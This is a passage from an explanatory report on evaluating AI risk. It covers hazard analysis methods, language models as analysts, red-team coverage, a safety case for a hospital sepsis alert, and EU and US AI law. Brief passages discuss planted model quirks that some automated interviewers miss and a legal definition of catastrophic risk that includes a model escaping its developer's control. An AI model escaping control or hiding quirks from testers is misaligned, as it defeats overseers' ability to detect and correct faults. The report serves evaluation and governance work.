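Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of failures on both. Together the teams found 83 different failures, so by this estimate they missed another 64. The estimate is too low if some failures were so obvious that both teams were bound to list them. It is too high if the teams described the same failure in different words and nobody noticed.

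The second team added 33 failures to the first team's 50, so a hospital that uses two teams will get a much better list. But because the teams agreed poorly, a hospital with only one team has little reason to trust that team's ranking.

STPA may have the same weakness. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that the results depend heavily on the control diagram, which analysts with different perspectives draw differently. The paper proposes fixed steps for drawing the diagram but does not test whether analysts who follow them reach the same results.

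### The missing doses

Shebl and colleagues also compared the two lists with the trust's database of reported incidents, which contained 22 relevant incidents from January 2006 to January 2009. Thirteen were of a type that the teams had listed, and nine were of a type that neither team had listed. In seven of those nine, a patient had missed a dose, which was the most commonly reported failure with these drugs.

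This test was easier than predicting future incidents, because the incidents had already happened when the teams met. The teams could have found the missing doses by reading the database first, and Shebl and colleagues recommend using such records.

The teams also expected most of the failures to occur at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams' estimates seem high by comparison, but they may have been right. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a hospital's reporting system picked up only about 6 percent of the harmful events that researchers found in patients' records. At that rate, one report a year would correspond to about 17 events, or more than one a month.

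Shebl and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not rely on FMEA alone. They value the discussion among people from different professions as they work through a process together, but warn that teams may try to lower the scores instead of protecting patients.

OpenAI put deployment simulation to a more demanding test by comparing the method's forecasts with failure rates after release, and it published the inaccurate forecasts as well as the accurate ones.

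### FMEA against STPA

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA has found everything older methods found, and more, in every comparison. Other researchers' comparisons are less one-sided.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three teams. Each team used FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards through the events that could cause it. The teams applied each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning. They had two hours for each task and wrote safety requirements for the software.

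| Method | Average share of the requirements, in percent | Average share of the types of requirement, in percent | Average time, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44 | 70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 33 | 63 | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23 | 40 | 88 |

STPA produced the most requirements but also took the longest. Per minute of work, its lead over FMEA shrinks from 36 to 10 percent.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of all real cases that a method finds. But the three averages add up to 100 percent. This would happen if the researchers counted a requirement once for each method that produced it, or if no two methods produced the same one. Either way, the column compares the lengths of the lists and does not show how many dangers a method missed. The results also come from only nine team reports by students with little experience of safety analysis.

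In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) carried out an FMEA of a car's collision avoidance system and compared it with an earlier STPA of the same system. They found neither method clearly better. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Eight of the FMEA hazards had no match in the STPA, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything. The paper's detailed list shows 11 STPA hazards with no match in the FMEA, although one of its diagrams shows nine.

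Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods give similar results, though STPA described causes in more detail. Neither analysis found a hazard due to human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but the system warns the driver first and brakes only if the driver does not respond. The fatal Uber crash shows that depending on a driver to respond can be dangerous.

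### Language models as analysts

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could add to experts' existing lists of possible failures in the Radiation Planning Assistant, software from the MD Anderson Cancer Center that plans radiation treatment automatically. Two earlier failure mode and effects analyses (FMEAs) had listed 68 failures for one kind of treatment and 290 for a wider range of the software's work.

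Medical physicists, engineers and programmers, each in their own way, asked four language models to suggest more possible failures. The models made 190 suggestions, which the team cut to 79 new failures by removing duplicates and suggestions that were too vague or irrelevant. The experts rated three of the 79 as high-risk. The highest-ranked failure was that staff skip a manual check because they assume the software has already done it. The fourth-ranked was that the software might work less well for some ethnic groups, so the exercise found both safety and fairness problems.

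The models were much worse at ranking. Their average RPN for the 79 failures was 110, while the experts' was 36. Two groups of users in South Africa found several of the top failures plausible but had not encountered most of them.

The study does not show how many failures the models would have missed, because the researchers left out failures that earlier FMEAs had listed. It also had no comparison group. Another team of experts might have found new failures without a language model, as the second antibiotics team did. To learn what the models add, researchers would have to give two similar teams the same amount of time and let only one use a model.

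Different models can also produce very different analyses. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues had five models carry out STPAs of an emergency brake, a drug pump and a drone's landing system. Although their program made every model consider all four kinds of unsafe control action for each command, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. When four of the models repeated the analyses, each model's count usually changed little, so a company that used only one model could mistake a stable result for a complete one. The researchers did not compare the lists with a human analysis or with real accidents, so the longest list is not necessarily the best.

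Long lists also take time to review. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. The researchers merged these into 50 and chose three to work on. One of their solutions was a dashboard for monitoring the app, but when they analysed the dashboard, they realised that nothing in their plan made sure anyone would look at it. The analysis changed their design, but this was a demonstration, and developers might have noticed the same gap without a formal method.

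A bad draft may also make the people who review it less thorough. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) argues that an engineer who starts from a model's analysis may not think beyond it. The paper cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. Missing entries are much harder for experts to notice than wrong ones. The paper's argument is theoretical, and it does not measure what engineers overlook. The hospital could guard against this problem by having staff write their own list before they see the model's, and could then count what was missing from each.

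### What practitioners thought

Between June and August 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). The interviewer asked how they managed these risks, then introduced FMEA and STPA and asked how they might use them. The practitioners thought both methods could bring useful structure to work that was often disjointed and inconsistent. The main obstacle was the industry's fast pace, which leaves little room for a formal process.

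Other research describes similar obstacles. Rismani and colleagues cite an earlier study with eight participants, which found that teams had too few incentives to analyse hazards and underestimated the effort a robust system requires. Hong and colleagues add that software developers often lack the expertise and that the paperwork takes too long.

These interviews recorded first impressions of the methods, not experience with them. The researchers found participants through their own networks and recommendations. All 30 already worked on social and ethical risks, and only two were engineers. Developers who have to meet a release date might be less enthusiastic. The interviews help explain why companies rarely use these methods, but they can't show whether using them improves products.

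### Would another red team find the same failures?

A red team's results depend on who is on the team, what they try and how long they have. Automated tests have a similar problem. In the tests with Bloom, a planted quirk was almost invisible with one interviewer model but clear with others, so a company that chose the wrong interviewer could have concluded that the quirk did not exist.

Coverage is even harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to attack a language model. Planting faults is a partial solution. Suppose engineers at the invented hospital put ten faults in a copy of the record-summarising assistant, and a red team that knows nothing about them finds six. The best estimate of the team's detection rate is 60 percent, but with only ten faults, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 26 to 88 percent. The team may also do worse on natural faults, which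 nobody designed to be findable.

The faults that the team missed can be more informative than the rate. If all four appear only in conversations in Arabic or Polish, the hospital needs testers who speak those languages, so that patients aren't the ones who find the assistant's real faults.

A report that a red team "found no serious problems" means very little by itself. Three English-speaking testers who spent an afternoon typing questions could write the same sentence as a team that spent a month with full access to the software. The hospital should ask how many attempts the testers made, what skills and access they had, and what they did not try.

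### A safety case for the sepsis alert

The managers deciding whether to switch on the hospital's sepsis alert may have results from an FMEA, a silent trial and several tests. A safety case connects these results in one argument. Suppose the hospital claims that, for the next six months, using the alert in the emergency department will be no more dangerous for any group of patients than working without it.

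The argument is that nurses will continue their usual checks, so the alert can only add to the sepsis cases they find. To be worth using, the alert must also find enough cases, and nurses must be able to respond without neglecting other patients. The hospital then gives evidence for each part of this argument and asks someone to argue against it.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Counterargument |
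|---|---|---|
| The alert finds most sepsis cases | In a four-week silent trial, it flagged 160 of 200 cases | It flagged only 20 of the 40 cases in patients on beta-blockers |
| Staff will know if laboratory results stop arriving | In a staged outage, a warning appeared within five minutes | The outage took place at noon, when an engineer was on duty |
| Nurses can respond in time | In a drill, they opened 19 of 20 alerts within ten minutes | The drill had two more nurses than a normal night shift |

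A more serious counterargument is that nurses who come to trust the alert may do their usual checks less often, which would leave a patient whom the alert misses worse off than before. Patients on beta-blockers would be in the greatest danger. The table contains no evidence on this, because nurses never see the alert in a silent trial.

The hospital could narrow the claim. It might use the alert only during the day at first, require the usual checks for every patient on beta-blockers, and count how often nurses carry them out. It could also decide in advance to switch the alert off if the number of checks falls by more than a tenth.

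Critics object that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who have to show that an alert is safe will naturally emphasise the 160 cases it found, and may never look at the results for each medication separately. A long, well-organised document can also reassure a manager who has no time to check it.

Defenders reply that people make the same assumptions without a safety case, and that writing them down lets others challenge them. In the example, perhaps nobody had stated that the alert's safety depended on the nurses' usual checks until somebody had to write out the argument.

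This reply is convincing only if a qualified person actually challenges the document and has the power to delay the release. The hospital could give a second team the same data and ask it to argue that the alert is dangerous. To help resolve the dispute, researchers could plant a serious flaw in a product's evidence, give some reviewers a safety case and others the same evidence without the argument, and count how many in each group find the flaw.

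### Who checks the work

The people who check a product often depend on the company that makes it, for their salary, their fee or their access to data.

| Who checks | Typical access | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A team inside the company | The model, its training data and records of real use | Managers can overrule it |
| An auditor whom the company pays | Whatever the contract allows | The company chooses the auditor and the questions |
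| An independent evaluator | The public product, or records from places that use it | It often cannot examine the model or the training data |

Internal teams can do work that outsiders cannot repeat. For example, OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates were more accurate when based on its private conversations than on the public ones available to outsiders. But good access does not guarantee that internal teams will influence the company's decisions. Some OpenAI testers thought the GPT-4o update behaved oddly, and the company released it anyway.

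A paid auditor may have more freedom to criticise but can answer only the questions in the contract. If an auditor of hiring software insists on checking whether the tool predicts job performance, as well as whether it selects similar shares of each group, the contract may go to a less demanding auditor.

Independent evaluators can choose their own questions if they can get the data. Researchers at the University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model because their hospital used it and had the patients' records. An evaluator who depends on a company for access is in a weaker position, even if the company isn't paying for the evaluation, because the company may refuse access next time.

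The hospital needs more than one of these checks. The company that sells the alert knows the model best, the night nurses know what happens when an alert goes off during their shift, and an outside evaluator can test the alert on records the company has never seen. The hospital should secure the evaluator's right to publish the results before it signs the contract, since the company is unlikely to grant that right after a bad result.

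### Does harm fall?

None of these studies of FMEA, STPA or language-model analysts measured whether fewer people were harmed. Rismani and colleagues cite research that credits safety engineering with a large fall in accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. But those fields use many safety practices at once, so their record cannot show how much each practice contributed or whether it would work as well for AI. Google's estimate of the incidents that STPA would have prevented was not based on a comparison with a similar service that did not use STPA.

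A randomised trial could provide better evidence. Researchers would have half of a group of hospitals analyse the hazards of their AI products in a set way, let the others carry on as before, and count serious incidents. If λ₁ is the yearly number of incidents per hospital without the practice and λ₂ the number with it, the trial needs about

n ≈ 7.84 · (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

hospitals in each half for one year. This gives it an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, if incidents occur independently. If the practice reduces incidents from two a year to one, 24 hospitals in each half are enough. If it reduces them from one every ten years to one every twenty, the trial needs about 470 in each half. Such a trial is therefore realistic for missed sepsis cases but not for rare disasters.

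The researchers could not rely on the hospitals' own incident reports. Staff who have just listed 50 possible failures will probably recognise and report more of them, so the practice could appear to increase harm even while reducing it. Reviewing patients' records in the same way at every hospital would avoid this problem but cost more.

Without such a trial, the hospital can still check whether an analysis led to a change that works. If its FMEA leads engineers to add a warning for late lactate results, they can delay some results on purpose and see whether a nurse responds. A response would show that the hospital had fixed one of the problems on its list, but it would not prove that fewer patients die.

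## What do laws and standards require?

The European Union (EU) will require companies that sell high-risk AI to look for unsafe and unfair failures together, but not before December 2027. The United States has no general law of this kind. State laws, consumer protection laws, civil rights rules and industry regulators each cover some failures, so a product can satisfy one regulator and still have a fault that another regulator covers.

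### One search for unsafe and unfair failures

The EU's AI Act is strictest about *high-risk* systems, which include AI in many medical devices and software for hiring or credit assessment. The main requirements are in Articles 9, 10 and 15, and Articles 72 and 73 cover the period after release. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

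| Article | What the provider must do | Example for the invented sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test before release | Find out what happens when lactate results stop arriving |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for harmful biases | Check how many records come from patients on beta-blockers |
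| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Make sure the alert copes with a change of laboratory units |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Track the share of sepsis cases the alert catches |
| 73 | Report serious incidents | Tell the authorities if the alert leads to unlawful discrimination |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers safety and fairness in one risk analysis, because providers must assess risks to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. They must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. They must try to remove a risk through better design before relying on safeguards, instructions or training. They must also choose their metrics and probability thresholds before testing, so they can't set a threshold to fit the results.

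The Act does not set those thresholds. The provider could decide that catching 60 percent of sepsis cases is enough, and System A, which misses 40 cases in 100, would then pass. The remaining risk only has to be one that the provider judges "acceptable". *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting that word using an older principle from safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company normally keeps reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Adding a warning about late laboratory results takes an engineer a few days, so the company would find it hard to justify leaving it out. It is debatable whether the company would also have to pay for a redesign that catches a few more cases.

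Article 10 deals with several faults that a parity test can miss. Providers must examine their assumptions about what the data measure. The US software that used cost as a stand-in for medical need relied on a faulty assumption of this kind. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. Providers must look for biases likely to affect health and safety, as well as those that lead to discrimination. The alert's weakness in patients on beta-blockers arguably counts as a health and safety bias, even though discrimination law doesn't protect these patients as a group.

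Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions. A hiring lottery could pass an audit of selection rates, but its seller would struggle to state any accuracy. The article is vaguer about robustness. It requires an "appropriate" level without giving a number, and the Act leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models. Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops, but only in systems that keep learning after release. The sepsis alert uses a fixed formula, so this rule would not apply to it, although its alerts can still distort the records that people use to judge it.

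To compare ethnic groups, a company needs to know patients' ethnicity, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets more organizations, including hospitals and others that use a system someone else developed, use sensitive data to find and correct bias. They may do so only if no other data would work, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This protects privacy but makes monitoring harder, because a bias that developers have corrected at one hospital can reappear at another, and the company would then have to collect the data again.

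### Who checks and who hears about failures

Many providers will assess their own compliance with the Act. Among the uses it lists, such as hiring, education and policing, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor before release. A company that sells hiring software therefore decides for itself whether it has complied, though national authorities can investigate later. If a medical device already needs an outside assessment, that assessment will also cover its AI.

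According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, the provider must actively collect data on how the system performs after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that monitoring should, where relevant, include interactions with other software. The alert's trouble with laboratory codes began in such an interaction. The 2026 amendment replaced a planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the Commission will publish with guidance by September 2, 2027. A flexible plan can suit a product better, but outsiders will find it harder to compare two companies' results.

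A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A company that wants to replace a faulty model quickly would be wise to keep a copy of the old one.

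For medical devices, the Act again separates safety from fairness in incident reporting. Device law already requires companies to report deaths and serious injuries, so reports under Article 73 cover only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Suppose the sepsis alert misses many older patients because they take beta-blockers. The company would report a death under device law. If the gap between age groups amounted to unlawful discrimination, the company would report that under the AI Act, and the authority would inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. Different officials could therefore read separate reports of the same fault. The amended Act requires market authorities and rights bodies to cooperate, which may help them notice the common cause.

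### A later start, and longer for old products

The high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028.

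The duty to report incidents is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu still lists August 2, 2026 as the date the duty starts. But according to a 2025 Council of the EU paper on the proposed delay, no system counts as high-risk until the rules for classifying systems apply. On this reading, the duty exists but does not yet apply to any product.

A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the starting date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. This rule makes more sense for a machine than for a predictive model. The sepsis alert can stay the same while patients, treatments and laboratory codes change around it, and it may then miss half of all cases without triggering any of these requirements. The rule also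 gives companies a reason to delay a redesign, even one that would improve the product as much as Epic's second sepsis model did.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive fills part of this gap. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. A patient injured by a defective alert could claim compensation from the alert's maker. The directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, but it does not treat discrimination alone as a ground for compensation.

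### General-purpose models

Separate EU rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and give information to companies that build products on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them (including by red teaming), reduce *systemic risks*, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces these rules itself.

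The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights. But the voluntary code of practice that many leading developers have signed lists only four risks that they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also consider whether other risks are systemic. Discrimination could be one of them, but it gets less attention, as it does in the companies' own safety frameworks.

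These rules can also divide supervision of a single failure between authorities. If the hospital's record-summarising assistant invents an allergy, the cause may lie in a model that the Commission supervises, while the harm occurs in a product that a national authority supervises. The amended Act puts both under the Commission's AI Office if companies in the same group developed the model and the product. Supervision would still be divided if the hospital's supplier had bought access to another company's model.

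### The US framework

The best-known general guidance in the United States is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). Its separate characteristics of a trustworthy system include reliability, safety, security, privacy and the management of harmful bias, but it recommends one process for managing all of them. An organisation assigns responsibilities (*govern*), identifies the context and the risks (*map*), tests for them (*measure*) and acts on the results (*manage*).

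The framework is voluntary, and no regulator checks compliance. NIST is revising it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction doesn't mention bias, so fairness may stay in the framework, perhaps in a narrower form. NIST is also adding guidance for particular sectors, and published a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure in April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

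Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing such as red teaming, or through an internal review while following NIST's guidance or a similar framework. This gives companies a reason to look for failures they might otherwise prefer not to know about.

### State laws on discrimination and catastrophe

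US states have mostly addressed discrimination and extreme danger in separate laws, and Illinois has both kinds. Since January 2026, Illinois employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring and promotion, even unintentionally. Texas prohibits companies from developing or using AI with the *intent* to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in outcomes is not enough to prove intent. A hiring model that rejects most women because it learned from a company's biased records could therefore violate the Illinois law but not the Texas one. Colorado passed a broader act in 2024 requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but lawmakers postponed it before it took effect.

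None of these laws requires evidence that a hiring tool predicts who will do the job well. Illinois law would allow the lottery as long as employers told applicants about the AI.

California's frontier law, also in force since January 2026, covers different failures. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A risk is catastrophic if it involves dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has also legislated on catastrophic risk.

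These laws would not apply to the hospital's alert. System A causes 8 avoidable deaths every four weeks, or about 104 a year, which is twice California's figure. But the deaths occur in separate incidents, nobody has used the alert as a weapon, and it isn't a frontier model. Lawmakers had good reason to keep the scope narrow, since a company can hardly report every wrong answer to the state. The narrow scope does, however, let a developer comply fully with a safety law while its model gives bad medical advice every day.

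In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### Where ordinary failures go

Most everyday failures in the United States therefore fall under laws that are older than modern AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2023 it brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition software had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used poor-quality pictures and had failed to test the software's accuracy, train its staff properly or track false matches. It also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for security for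 five years.

In this case, the FTC used existing law to address both fairness and reliability. Its complaint described failures that had harmed customers in general and some groups more than others. But the FTC acted only after the company had used the software for years. The agency's priorities can also change with its leadership. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews.

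Courts provide another remedy. In August 2025, a Miami jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla over a fatal crash in 2019. The driver had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla blamed him. The jury held him mostly responsible but found Tesla one-third responsible, and did not accept that his mistake excused the design. Tesla said it would appeal.

Raji and colleagues cite a review that found few AI ethics guidelines acknowledge that a product might not work as advertised. Liability law allows for this possibility, because a claim usually begins with something that went wrong. But someone has to know about the failure and prove it, and a patient whom an alert missed may never find out.

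### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. For most AI devices, the company must show that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. A company can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates, including how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new review each time it retrains a model. After release, manufacturers must generally report deaths and serious injuries within 30 days, and hospitals must report deaths within 10 working days.

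Some software that supports clinicians' decisions doesn't count as a medical device under US law, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A nurse who sees only a score of 83 can't do that, so the sepsis alert might need FDA review, while a program that lists the relevant test results and guidelines might not.

Discrimination in hospitals is mainly the responsibility of a different office in the same government department. A 2024 rule gave hospitals that receive federal money until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The patient-selection software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, so a hospital that searched for tools that do could have overlooked one of the best-known examples of racial bias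 in medicine. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply to such software.

### Driverless vehicles

Car regulation in the United States relies much more on fixing problems after release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves driving software in advance, though some states require permits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and can order a recall, which for software usually means an update.

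In September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, and in December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 illegal passes of its buses by Waymo cars that school year, some of them after the company had updated the software. The regulator had obtained a correction before anyone was hurt, but the evidence on whether it worked came from cameras on the school buses, since a recall notice could not prove that.

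European law, by contrast, requires cars to be approved before they are sold. The AI Act's requirements do not apply to cars directly, but EU lawmakers are supposed to add corresponding requirements to vehicle law.

### Standards for cars that work as designed

A standard describes how experts think a job should be done. It has legal force only if a law or contract requires it or, as with some EU standards, if a company that follows it is presumed to have complied with the law. The National Academies distinguish general standards for a technology, such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems, from standards for one industry. Three industry standards matter most for driverless vehicles.

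ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as the Uber test car's failure to classify a pedestrian consistently. The standard requires engineers to sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers must then reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level and search for unknown ones until they have good evidence that few remain. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

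ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to machine learning. Engineers have to derive requirements for the training and test data from the vehicle's safety goals, explain why the evidence for the model is sufficient, and keep checking the model after release. If a car must stop for pedestrians, for example, they have to show that the data include enough people in wheelchairs, at night and in the rain. This safety requirement would also prevent a form of unfairness.

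UL 4600 requires a company to write a safety case covering the whole vehicle, including how people maintain and supervise it. The company has to update the safety case when experience contradicts it. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate, so two companies can both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

Following these standards is harder with machine learning than with ordinary software. A self-driving car may be safe only on motorways in good weather, so it needs to recognise fog and not drive in it. The National Academies point out that if the car uses a learned model to detect fog, that model will also make mistakes.

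### Paperwork without safety

Critics say that such rules produce documents instead of safer products. New York City's experience supports this criticism. Since 2023, employers there who use automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly bias audit. The audit compares selection rates by race and sex, but the law sets no limit on the gap and does not require a test of whether the tool works. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

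The evidence from Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, is more mixed. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The duty to report did not protect the woman or stop Cruise from filing misleading reports, but it made the omission an offence. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company recalled 950 cars. It later paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

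In both cases, the result depended on whether an official compared the documents with evidence the company did not control. The New York City agency mostly did not, while investigators in the Cruise case had video of the crash. The EU's duties for high-risk systems have not yet been enforced. When they apply, an authority that only reads the file on the sepsis alert will learn that the company says it tested a change of laboratory units. To find out whether the alert would still work, the authority would have to send it a lactate value in the new units.
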